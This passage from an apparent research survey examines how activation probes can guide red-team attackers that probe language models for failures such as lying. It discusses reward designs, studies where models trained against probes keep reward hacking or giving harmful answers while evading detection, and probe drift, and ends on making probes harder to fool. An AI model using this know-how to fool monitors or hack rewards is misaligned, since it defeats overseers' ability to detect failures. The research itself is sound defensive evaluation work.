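Suppose attack A makes the target lie, so the judge gives it 1, and its probe score is 0.6. Attack B gets an honest answer, so the judge gives it 0, but its probe score is 0.95. If the reward is judge + w × probe, A's reward is 1 + 0.6w and B's is 0.95w, so B gets the higher reward when w exceeds about 2.86.

Keeping w below 2.86 gives A a higher reward than B, but GRPO compares the two only when they are in the same group. With w at 0.1, B's advantage is −0.45 in a group of A, B and two failed attacks with probe scores of 0.1, so the attacker learns to avoid B. If a third failed attack with the same probe score replaces A, B's advantage rises to +1.73. When real failures are rare, B will nearly always be in a group without one.

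Multiplying the scores removes this problem. If the reward is judge × probe, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0, whatever else is in the group. But if all the attacks fail, all the rewards are 0 and the attacker learns nothing, as it would with the judge alone.

Using the product as the reward misdirects the attacker even when some attacks succeed. If two attacks both make the target lie but have probe scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets nine times the reward. The attacker learns to find lies that the probe already detects and to neglect those the probe misses, which may be the ones testers most need to know about.

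Yeung and Ramaswamy tried a product reward in Countdown, and accuracy did not collapse. The share of correct first answers was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% when they trained on the checking program alone, though the difference was not significant in their more cautious analysis. They attribute the stability to a cap on the reward for wrong answers. The checking program gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in a valid format and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer could not earn more than 0.1.

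That cap might not have worked with GRPO. If four answers are all wrong but in a valid format, their rewards are 0.1 × probe. Probe scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 give the same rewards as in the first table, so GRPO would divide by their spread and again give the highest-scoring wrong answer an advantage of 1.72. The model also got about 29% of the problems right before this training began, so many groups contained a correct answer to learn from. In red-teaming for rare failures, far more groups would contain no successful attack.

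Testers can also use a yes-or-no check as a gate, multiplying the reward by 1 if an attack passes and by 0 if it fails. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains an attacker to find prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. An attack that breaks the rules of the exercise earns 0 whatever the target does. For attacks on the model's refusals, the researchers added two filters against reward hacking. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

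A plausibility filter could block the strings of odd words that a token-by-token search might use to raise a probe score, but it would not block the car-dealer story, which a real user could easily have written.

If the judge gives every attack in a group the same score, only the probe can separate them, so however the two scores are combined, the reward either depends on the probe alone or provides no signal. A judge that gives partial credit reduces the number of such groups, which is one reason Liu and colleagues used graded scores. But partial credit also gives the attacker more of the judge's errors to exploit. Neither adding nor multiplying the scores corrects a false win, because both formulas rely on the judge's score being correct.

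### Rewarding changes in the probe score

In a conversation with several turns, testers can reward changes in the probe score instead of its level. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do this without changing which strategies are best. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Each step from s to the next state s′ then earns a bonus of

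F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which was 0.9 in Jao and Lampinen's audits. As in those audits, the state would be the conversation so far, and its potential could be the probe score.

The minus sign is there to prevent a familiar kind of reward hacking. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for moving towards its goal but was not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. An attacker that earned a bonus for every rise in the probe score could likewise mention a swindler, change the subject, and mention the swindler again to collect another bonus. With potential-based shaping, the attacker loses the bonus whenever the score falls.

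Testers must also set the potential to zero at the end of the conversation, so that the attacker loses any reward it gained by raising the potential. The table shows two conversations that start with a probe score of 0.2, with γ = 1 for simplicity.

| | Change after turn 1 | Change after turn 2 | Change at the end | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer story (0.2 → 0.5 → 0.9 → 0) | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
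| Plain questions (0.2 → 0.2 → 0.1 → 0) | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Both conversations end up with the same total, because each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general formula for a conversation of T steps:

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

G is the total reward without shaping, and G′ is the total with it. If the final potential Φ(s_T) is zero, they differ only by Φ(s₀), which depends on the state before the attacker's first message, so the attacker can't affect it.

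*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can make an agent prefer the wrong goal if the final potential isn't zero. In its example, an agent chooses between a goal with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and a goal with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first goal gives the agent far more total reward. In red-teaming, keeping the last probe score as the final potential would have the same effect as adding a bonus for ending on a high score, which is the same as using the additive reward.

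If testers follow this rule, the guarantee holds however bad the probe is. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that it holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. Testers could therefore retrain the probe on what the attacker finds and keep the guarantee.

#### Why the bonus often gives no help

In many red-teaming set-ups, the cancellation that makes shaping safe also stops it from guiding the attacker. An attacker that sends a single message has only one step, from the goal it was given to the end of the conversation. If the final potential is zero, its bonus is −Φ(s₀) whatever it writes. The dealer story and a plain question both get −0.2, and subtracting the group's mean cancels this shared bonus.

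The same is true of an attacker that has long conversations but receives one total reward for each. In a group-relative update, all the conversations about a goal start from the same state, so shaping changes every total by the same amount and the advantages are what they would have been without the probe.

Crediting each message with all the rewards that follow it doesn't help either. From any point s in the conversation, the remaining bonuses add up to −Φ(s), which is fixed before the attacker writes its next message. Subtracting such a number can make training less noisy, but on average it doesn't favour one message over another. Yeung and Ramaswamy proposed using their probe in a related way, by subtracting a number based on the other attempts' probe scores instead of their average reward. They wrote the code but did not compare the two methods.

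Shaping can help an attacker that learns to estimate the value of each state in a conversation. It updates this estimate after every turn, using that turn's reward and its estimate for the next state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes a connection between shaping and a learner's initial value estimates. In effect, the probe provides a first guess about which conversations are promising, which the attacker can then correct from experience.

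In the car-dealer example, the attacker would at first favour the story because the early turns earn a bonus. If no lie followed, a deduction at the end would cancel the bonus each time, and the estimated value of telling the story would fall. If lies followed, the judge's reward would keep the estimate high. The probe's influence would therefore fade as the attacker gained experience.

This requires a trained value estimator, which GRPO was designed to avoid. Jao and Lampinen used their probes only to rank messages, but the probes would be natural candidates for the potential because they predict future judge scores. None of these works tests shaping on a red-team attacker.

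The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the attacker will find a failure, or how quickly. If no attack ever succeeds during training, the attacker has no experience that favours one strategy over another once the bonuses cancel out.

The table compares the rewards using attacks A and B, assuming that both start from a probe score of 0.2 and that γ = 1.

| Reward | A (target lies) | B (target is honest) | When every attack in the group fails |
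|---|---|---|---|
| Judge + 0.1 × probe | 1.06 | 0.095 | Reinforces the highest probe score |
| Judge + 3 × probe | 2.80 | 2.85 | Reinforces the highest probe score |
| Judge × probe | 0.60 | 0 | No signal |
| Judge + shaped probe, one total per conversation | 0.80 | −0.20 | No signal |
| Judge + shaped probe, with learned value estimates | 0.80 | −0.20 | Temporary guidance from the probe |

### Using the probe to choose what the attacker learns from

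Testers can also leave the probe out of the reward and use it to choose which attacks to train on. Yeung and Ramaswamy tried this kind of selection in Countdown. The model made eight attempts at each problem, the probe picked the best four, and only those four affected the model's weights. The checking program still supplied the reward.

With the selection, 59.8% of first answers were correct, compared with 58.3% without it, a difference that was again not significant in the more cautious analysis. But the average number of answers the model wrote per attempt fell from 1.83 to 0.91, even though the reward included no incentive to write fewer. A probe can therefore influence a model's style even if its score is not part of the reward.

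Wong and colleagues tested a similar idea by dropping the responses that a probe flagged instead of penalising them. The model no longer learned to shift its activations away from the probe, but it could still hack the reward with responses that the probe had misjudged from the start. An attacker facing a frozen target can hack the reward only in this second way, so dropping attacks instead of penalising them would not prevent it.

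For a red-team attacker, selection would mean writing more attacks than needed, running the target on all of them and sending the judge only those the probe rates most promising. The story about the crooked dealer might be selected, but it would earn no reward unless the target lied. The gain depends on how much selection raises the success rate. If one attack in a thousand succeeds, about 0.4% of groups of four contain a success. If the selected attacks are twice as likely to succeed, that rises to 0.8%, and the other 99.2% of groups still provide no learning signal.

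## What does research on obfuscated activations add?

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (December 2024) that they could make several kinds of activation monitor miss behaviour that still occurred. These cases are missed detections in the table of four outcomes, because the model fails without a high probe score. They are the opposite of probe-only hits, where the score is high but the failure doesn't occur. Both show that a probe's score doesn't always match the model's behaviour.

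Much of the later work is about what happens when developers penalise a model for its probe score during training. The model's weights change in these studies, unlike those of a frozen red-teaming target. But the researchers usually measured both the probe score and the behaviour, which is rare in work on probe-guided attackers.

### Why one error rate doesn't give the other

A change in the model can raise a probe's miss rate (the share of failures that score below its threshold) while lowering its false-alarm rate, or do the reverse.

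Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 2 for a chatbot's lies and 0 for its honest replies, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the probe flags every reply that scores above 1, it misses 16% of the lies and falsely flags 16% of the honest replies. If training then lowers every score by 1.5, the probe misses 69% of the lies but falsely flags only 0.6% of the honest replies. The AUC stays at 0.92 because it depends only on how the lies rank against the honest replies.

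This probe would now do much worse in a study that counted misses, but an attacker would also find it much harder to trigger with honest replies. A high rate of obfuscation therefore doesn't imply a high rate of probe-only hits.

The incentives also differ, because a model trained with a probe penalty benefits from lowering the probe's score, while an attacker rewarded with that score benefits from raising it.

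### What a probe penalty can lead to

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) maps the possible results of such a penalty. The researchers used reinforcement learning on coding problems where a model can earn the reward by hard-coding the answers that the tests expect. They added a penalty based on a deception probe and distinguished three outcomes:

- *Honesty*: the model solves the problems without cheating.
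- *Obfuscated policy*: the model cheats, but in responses that the probe scores as honest.
- *Obfuscated activations*: the model cheats, and its internal representations have changed so that cheating no longer triggers the probe.

Training could produce an honest model when it combined a large enough probe penalty with a large enough KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving its output probabilities from their starting values. The model's representations drifted during reinforcement learning with or without the probe penalty. The researchers concluded that this drift caused the obfuscated activations, and that the probe penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies.

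The mathematics of training gives a reason to expect this. Let y be a response, π(y) the probability that the model writes it, and s(y) its probe score. The slope of the average score with respect to the model's weights has two parts:

∇E[s(y)] = E[s(y)·∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)]

Suppose the chatbot tells a car buyer that a cracked engine is sound, and the probe scores this lie 0.9. Training on the first part makes high-scoring replies like this one less likely, while training on the second part changes the weights so that the identical reply scores lower.

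A developer who uses the score only as a reward trains on the first part. The second part is included only if the developer lets the gradient flow through the probe into the model. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, point out that the activations can still change when the developer uses only the first part. The weights that determine which replies are likely also produce the activations, so training can change the score of a given reply as a side effect.

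### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the more direct method, in which the gradient flows through the probe. The model writes a completion, the probe gives each token a raw score z (with no sigmoid), and the loss averages

max(0, 1 + z)

over the tokens. A token adds nothing once its score is −1 or lower. Apart from a KL penalty, this was the only training signal, so nothing told the model what a good answer looked like.

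In the harmfulness experiments, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. With the probe frozen, its loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which automatically rates harmfulness from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe.

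The activations for harmful and benign completions had both moved towards the probe's safe side. The two groups remained separable, but the harmful completions now scored below the fixed threshold, much as in the example where every score dropped by 1.5.

Harmfulness fell substantially once the researchers refitted the probe to the model's current activations after every update, while the models' average score on three general benchmarks stayed close to its starting value. They started each refit from the previous probe's weights, but starting from scratch worked about as well. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90° during training.

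They also trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them, again without losing general ability. The honest answers were coherent and challenged false premises in the prompts.

At the checkpoints the researchers selected, at most 1% of responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals, but some of the others were not useful answers. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other responses were empty or broken text, especially from Mistral. A judge that measures only harmfulness would count all of these as successes, which is one reason to measure usefulness separately.

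#### Could new probes still read the property?

The researchers trained models against updated probes, then fitted new linear probes to the selected models. The new probes had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, the AUCs were 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. New probes also worked on the models trained against frozen probes. The information was still in the activations, even where the original probe had stopped detecting it.

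Most of these tests used labelled examples similar to the new probes' training data. On MASK, a new dishonesty probe reached an AUC of only 0.69 to 0.72. Training against probes may explain little of this low score, because a probe on the original model reached only 0.73 there.

Fel and colleagues reran the harmfulness experiment and checked the original probe as well as new ones. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not they refitted the probe used for training. New probes reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86. The claim in the study's title that monitorability survives is therefore true only for a tester who can fit a new probe.

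They also tried using the score only as a reward, and repeated the comparison on Countdown, the number game in which a model could cheat by opening a forbidden file.

| Task and measure | How the score entered training | Original probe before | Original probe after | New linear probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, AUC | Gradient through the probe | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmfulness, AUC | Reward only | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | — |
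| Countdown, balanced accuracy | Gradient through the probe | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Countdown, balanced accuracy | Reward only | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

Cheating on Countdown nearly disappeared with either method, so a damaged probe doesn't prove that the model kept misbehaving. The harmfulness results come from one training run per setting, but the results on both tasks agree. The damage can grow with longer training. After 400 updates with the gradient flowing through the probe, the original probe's AUC on Mistral was 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones.

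Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, found a similar difference in a coding environment. They prepared a monitor on a model that rarely cheated, then used it during reinforcement learning that would otherwise have made cheating common. When they used the frozen monitor to adjust the reward, it kept the cheating rate near zero for 720 steps in all three runs and could still detect nearly all of a fixed set of known cheating responses. When the gradient flowed through the monitor instead, it no longer detected those responses by step 720.

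### Does the model learn to fool the probe, or does it just drift?

If a penalised model's probe score falls while it keeps cheating, training may have specifically favoured changes that hide the cheating from the probe. Alternatively, training on cheating may have changed how the model represents cheating, which caused the probe to fail as a by-product.

Wong and colleagues argue that the first happens even when the score is only a reward. Their model, Qwen3-4B, could pass coding tests by overwriting the function that ran them. In their first experiments, a probe penalty had kept this hack at 0% in three runs. Across all the monitors they tried, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points in the runs where hacking took hold, but there were too few of these runs to show whether the model had learned to evade the monitors.

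For the later study they ran each setting ten times and used a probe trained on data from other tasks. Most of the runs with a probe penalty now ended in hacking. To find out why, they scored the same responses with activations from the trained model and from the original one:

drift = score from the trained model − score from the original model

The text is the same in both cases, so any difference comes from the weights. In the penalised runs, the model first adopted hacks that the probe had misclassified from the start. The activations drifted only after hacking had become common, by an average of −0.24 on the probe's scale from 0 to 1. The drift centred on the layer the probe read, with some in a nearby layer and none in a much earlier one. It tended to be larger when the penalty made up more of the total reward.

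An author of *The Obfuscation Atlas* disputed the explanation for the drift, though not the drift itself, and suggested that a model trained on its own hacks stops treating hacking as deceptive. To test this, the author compared several kinds of training in the same environment and used a 20-question quiz to measure how far a model endorses overriding an evaluation.

| Training | Change in probe score | Quiz score (higher means more endorsement) |
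|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning without a probe penalty | −0.17 | 10 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning with a probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 of 20 |
| Imitating responses from the penalised models | −0.27 | 12 of 20 |
| Imitating hacks that the original model wrote on request | −0.13 | 10 of 20 |

In the second row, much of the drift occurs without any penalty to evade. In the fourth row, the model reaches the full drift just by imitating text, with no probe involved in its own training. This suggests that the penalty may work mainly by changing which hacks the model writes, and that training on those hacks then changes the representations. The penalty still contributes indirectly to the drift in the fourth row, because it helped select the text that the model imitated.

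The author explains differently why drift was concentrated at the monitored layer. That layer already carried the clearest signal of deception, so a real change in how the model regards hacking could show up most strongly there. The author also found a large shift in a later layer that no probe had monitored, and that shift was similar in models trained without a penalty.

Drift is common even in training unrelated to misbehaviour. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes for four safety-related properties after routine changes to two models. After fine-tuning with small add-on weights, a common method, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Compression without fine-tuning had this effect in only about 2%. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the models still represented the properties, but in a shifted form. A fall in a probe's score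 is therefore weak evidence of evasion unless researchers compare it with the fall after similar training that doesn't use the probe.

The drift explanation fits least well with runs that had little or no hacking to train on. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, the penalty suppressed hacking completely, yet the activations still drifted substantially. A probe trained on examples of this hack also suppressed hacking, but the average drift was −0.32 in runs with a new random seed. Some of this drift might still come from attempted hacks that failed or came with a correct solution, which the researchers did not count as reward hacking.

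The two groups may disagree partly because they measured different things. Wong and colleagues tracked the score itself, while Fel and colleagues mostly tracked how well the probe ranked harmful examples above safe ones. If all scores fall together, the score can drift a long way without changing the ranking. In one run where Fel and colleagues used the score as a reward, the difference between the average harmful and safe activations rotated by about 50°, but the original probe's AUC was still 0.84.

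Fel and colleagues prefer the word "circumvention" to "obfuscation" because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal, which gradient descent doesn't have. The evidence so far suggests that drift accounts for a large part of the effect, but it is unclear how much a reward penalty adds. A direct test would train two models on the same hacking responses, with a probe penalty for only one, and compare their drift.

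### What carries over to a frozen target

An attacker facing a frozen target can change only the text, so it can't cause any drift. Testers can save every input and score it later with another probe, because the target won't have changed.

The attacker can still exploit errors that the probe makes on some kinds of text. Wong and colleagues' model did this before its activations drifted, and obfuscated policies in *The Obfuscation Atlas* arise the same way. But those models were penalised by the probe and exploited its misses, whereas the attacker needs false alarms. It is plausible that an attacker would find false alarms too, but these results don't show how quickly or how often.

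The runs in which Fel and colleagues computed the reward from a frozen copy of the original model are a closer parallel. Training could not change the frozen copy's representations, so the model being trained, like the attacker, could raise its reward only through its text. With long training, its answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were of little use.

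The advantage of refitting probes applies less directly to a frozen target. Refitting helped in the training studies because the model's representations kept changing, and the researchers could run their original labelled examples through the changed model to get new activations. A frozen target would produce the same activations for those examples as before, so a tester would need new examples to correct the probe, such as honest replies that it had wrongly flagged.

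Research on drift still matters when a developer updates the target between audits. A probe fitted to last month's version may score the same inputs differently on this month's version, even if the model behaves identically. A tester who compares attackers across versions could then mistake drift in the target for a change in what the attackers found.

If the developer trained the target model with the gradient flowing through a deception probe, that probe may now give some of the model's lies a low score and steer an attacker away from them.

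## Which probes are harder to game?

Testers choose a probe's training examples, its labels, the rule for combining token scores and the shape of its decision boundary, and each choice affects how often harmless text triggers the probe. Most of the evidence comes from fixed collections of harmless text, so it is more useful for identifying a probe's errors than for estimating how quickly an attacker would find them.

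### Harmless examples that resemble the failure

In the two-number example, the probe treated talk of swindling (h₂) as a sign of lying because it rose together with the real cause (h₁) in the training data. If testers add honest replies about crooked dealers, near (0, 4), and label them harmless, the boundary that stays as far as possible from both groups becomes h₁ = 1.5, so h₂ no longer affects the score. The new probe also catches the lie at (2.5, 0), which the old one missed.

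*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tried this remedy on agents built from six open models in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The probes detect whether an agent has just read an injected instruction. The usual training data come only from attacked runs, with moments just after the agent reads an injection labelled positive and all other moments labelled negative.

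A probe can do well on such data by learning when injections tend to arrive and how much text they add. A classifier given only seven numbers about the conversation, such as its length and the number of messages so far, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore added two harmless examples for each attack in one common format. A *clean twin* is the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. A *look-alike* keeps the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also added other moments from clean runs, and used injected requests without the formatting as additional positive examples. The table gives the median share of each kind of text that the probes flagged across the six models.

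| Text | Familiar applications, usual data | Familiar applications, matched data | New applications, usual data | New applications, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Injections without the formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The two probes also differ in how the researchers fitted the weights. With the fitting method held constant, the added data still cut false alarms in familiar applications from 59% to 17% on clean twins and from 95% to 11% on look-alikes.

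The improved probe's main drawback, shown in the last row, is that it gave lower scores overall in new applications, so it missed 42% of the unformatted injections at the default threshold. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal traffic in the training applications, it caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, about the same as the usual probe's 80%.

Each addition also fixed only the shortcut it was designed for. Adding only clean twins left 89% of look-alikes flagged, and adding only look-alikes left 37% of twins flagged. Testers therefore have to guess what a probe might confuse with the failure. Bajwa and Poesio guessed that a probe might confuse sycophancy with agreement, so 29% of their harmless examples are replies that agree with a user who is right.

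A probe can still mistake harmless prompts for harmful ones even when its training data include similar harmless examples. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using harmless security questions among the negative examples. The probe they selected still flagged 6.7% of new harmless security questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts.

### Labels based on what the target does

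Kale and Vishwanath's labels record whether an agent has read an injection, even if it didn't obey. In the attack format they studied most closely, the agents carried out the injected task in only 9% to 30% of runs. A probe that matched these labels perfectly would fire in every attacked run, including the 70% to 91% in which the agent did not carry out the task. Such a probe would suit a filter that passes suspicious text to a second check, but it would give a red-team attacker credit for many failed attacks.

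In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) labelled what the target did as well as what the user asked for. They built a probe for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. An automated red-teamer tried to get agents to help with cyberattacks. The researchers combined the resulting traces (records of an agent's messages, reasoning and tool use) with traces from real use and outside vendors. A judge model divided each trace into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labelled each one. If the target refused a harmful request, the judge labelled the request harmful and the refusal harmless.

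For comparison, the researchers trained otherwise identical probes with one label per trace. They measured how well each probe ranked harmful chunks above harmless ones at false-alarm rates up to 10%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on chunk labels scored 0.90 for requests and 0.86 for the target's own contributions, while those trained on trace labels scored 0.64 and 0.61. The trace-label probes were slightly better at detecting whether a trace contained any harm (0.958 against 0.947). An attacker guided by a trace-label probe could therefore score well with a harmful request that the target refuses.

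Chunk labels didn't remove this problem. At the setting meant to flag at most 5% of harmless traces, the main probe flagged 21.0% of harmless chunks in traces that also contained harm, but only 0.80% of chunks in entirely harmless traces. Many of the flagged chunks that the researchers read in harmful traces seemed to contain harm that the judge had missed, so the true false-alarm rate is probably lower than 21%. But many red-team attackers produce conversations that contain harmful requests.

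Labels of this quality take a lot of compute to produce. The judge made several model calls per chunk, and accuracy was still improving with over a million labelled chunks in the training set. Rare failures are also harder to train on because the target produces few positive examples. Testers can partly make up for this with another model's traces. A probe trained on Beam's activations as it read DeepSeek V4.1's traces scored 0.897 on Beam's own traces, compared with 0.926 for a probe trained on Beam's traces.

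A direction derived from examples of a behaviour may still respond to text about that behaviour. Goodfire built probes to detect agents cheating on their tasks. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that models reading the agent's reasoning miss. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

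Goodfire used simple synthetic code examples to find a direction that accompanies cheating, then looked for internet texts that activate it strongly. One describes computers designed to do well on speed tests, and another describes an image model that hid information it would need later. Goodfire presents these texts as evidence that the direction represents a real concept. But both texts describe gaming a measure rather than do it, so they also suggest that an attacker could raise the probe's score by mentioning the subject.

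Goodfire found cheating in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. When a behaviour is that common, most of a probe's alarms are correct even if it makes many errors, so good results on these runs may not carry over to rare failures.

### Combining the token scores

The rule for combining token scores determines how much of the text an attacker has to influence. If a probe averages over 1,000 tokens, each token contributes a thousandth of the result, but if it takes the maximum, a single token can trigger it. A probe that takes the maximum can also be triggered by chance on long harmless texts. Suppose each token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold. A 1,000-token prompt then causes a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt almost always does.

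Kramár and colleagues compared such rules on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens and on multi-turn conversations.

| How the probe combines scores | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 0.5% | 8.2% | 99.1% |
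| Maximum of a moving average of linear scores | 13.6% | 75.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention, with learned weights for the tokens | 0.0% | 3.3% | 87.9% |
| Sum of the maxima of 20 learned scores | 82.1% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in any ten-token window (selected) | 1.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.2% | 4.9% | 1.3% |

The mean rarely raised an alarm on long prompts, whether false or correct, because a short harmful request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The windowed rule avoided most false alarms and most missed harmful requests. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

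The researchers set every threshold on short prompts, so some of the differences come from thresholds that don't suit long text. The figures for security conversations all match fractions of 61, so they probably come from only 61 conversations.

The earlier search over SAE latents supports this, since it beat natural examples far more often when maximising a latent's peak than its average. A probe's mean score is therefore probably harder for an attacker to push up, but it can miss a lie that takes up one sentence of a long reply.

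Alfano and colleagues kept the maximum but trained the probe to avoid false peaks. Their method weights each token within a chunk in proportion to exp(s/0.1), where s is the token's raw score, so a token scoring 2.0 counts about 7.4 times as much as one scoring 1.8. In a harmless chunk, most of the correction therefore goes to the tokens most likely to cause a false alarm.

Testers also choose which tokens to include in a probe's score. For deception and sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio score only the assistant's reply. The attacker's message still influences the activations in that reply, but its words can't raise the score directly, as they can with Jao and Lampinen's average. Bajwa and Poesio also found that no single rule for combining scores was best for every behaviour.

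### Linear and more flexible probes

A linear probe adds up evidence, so a large amount of one feature can make up for the absence of another. More flexible probes can require features to occur together. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend a linear probe with terms that multiply activations:

score = b + w·h + Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣ·h)² + higher powers

Here the uᵣ are learned directions and the λᵣ are their weights. For some categories of harmful prompt, the probe improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe. It computes the terms in order and stops once its prediction is confident, so only ambiguous prompts need the extra computation.

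Using a product in a probe can prevent some false alarms and create others. In the two-number example, a probe that fires when h₁ × h₂ exceeds 2.25 detects the lies at (3, 3) and doesn't fire on the honest story at (0, 4), where the product is 0. But it also fires at (−2, −2), where the product is 4 and the linear probe wouldn't fire. If the training data contain nothing near that point, testers won't notice the error, but a search might find it.

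In the Gemini tests, the more flexible probes mainly reduced missed attacks. The selected probe missed 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks, compared with 70.5% for the linear probe. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 1.05% for the mean of linear scores, but slightly more of the harmless security conversations.

Alfano and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared a probe that scores each token separately with one that carries information forward from earlier tokens. At matched settings, the second probe detected more harmful chunks (93.1% against 83.3%) but also flagged slightly more harmless ones (10.8% against 8.7%). Flexibility didn't always help, since an attention probe like those tested on Gemini detected 88.4% of harmful chunks but flagged 16.7% of harmless ones.

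Linear probes remain attractive because they take almost no compute to run. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that these probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. On roughly 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, the linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) was nearly as robust as separate classifiers. That test measured harmful exchanges that got past the probe, so it provides little evidence about how easily harmless text would trigger it.

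### Why test accuracy doesn't predict resistance to search

A test set measures how often a probe errs on average, while an attacker needs only the inputs on which it errs. If each candidate has a probability f of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one among n independent candidates is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false-positive rate of f = 1%, an audit of 96 candidate messages has a 62% chance of containing at least one false alarm, even if the attacker ignores the probe's score. An attacker that follows the score can do much better than chance. GPT-5 caused false alarms in Blandfort and Graham's high-stakes probe in most of its conversations, although the probe had an AUC of 0.91 on unfamiliar datasets.

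A perfect result on a test set doesn't rule out false alarms. One of the text-based monitors that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate still extends to 0.12%, or 12 false alarms in 10,000 similar sessions.

An attacker can also switch to material on which the probe is wrong more often. The table shows how widely false alarms from Alfano and colleagues' probe varied across sources of harmless material at fixed thresholds.

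| Harmless material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Coding sessions by real users | 0.56% |
| Traces from the researchers' own red-teaming | 2.5% |
| Cybersecurity requests from a public benchmark | 5.7% |
| Traces from real deployments | 6.9% |
| Traces from Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% |
| Traces from Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | 19.3% |

The Gray Swan figure is uncertain because it seems to represent 11 of only 57 traces. Even without it, the rates differ by a factor of 17.

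Test sets can also share the shortcuts in the training data. On the standard test, Kale and Vishwanath's probes all had AUCs close to 1.00 in familiar applications, regardless of training data. When the test compared attacks with matched clean versions, the usual probe's AUC fell to 0.87, while the improved probe's was 0.98. The forum post *when benchmarks lie evaluating malicious prompt classifiers* recommends testing on novel data for this reason and draws on 18 public datasets. This can expose shortcuts peculiar to one dataset, but the result is still an average over text that nobody selected for its probe score.

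Recorded attacks have a similar limitation. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks by Gray Swan's automated red-teamer, 0.56% succeeded without triggering the probe, compared with 8.27% that succeeded when there was no probe. The red-teamer had attacked Beam without feedback from the probe, so it had no chance to adapt.

### Retraining on the attacker's finds

When an attacker triggers a probe with harmless text, testers can label the text harmless, add it to the training data and refit the probe. This works like adding matched examples, except that the attacker finds the text the probe misclassifies, so testers don't have to guess it.

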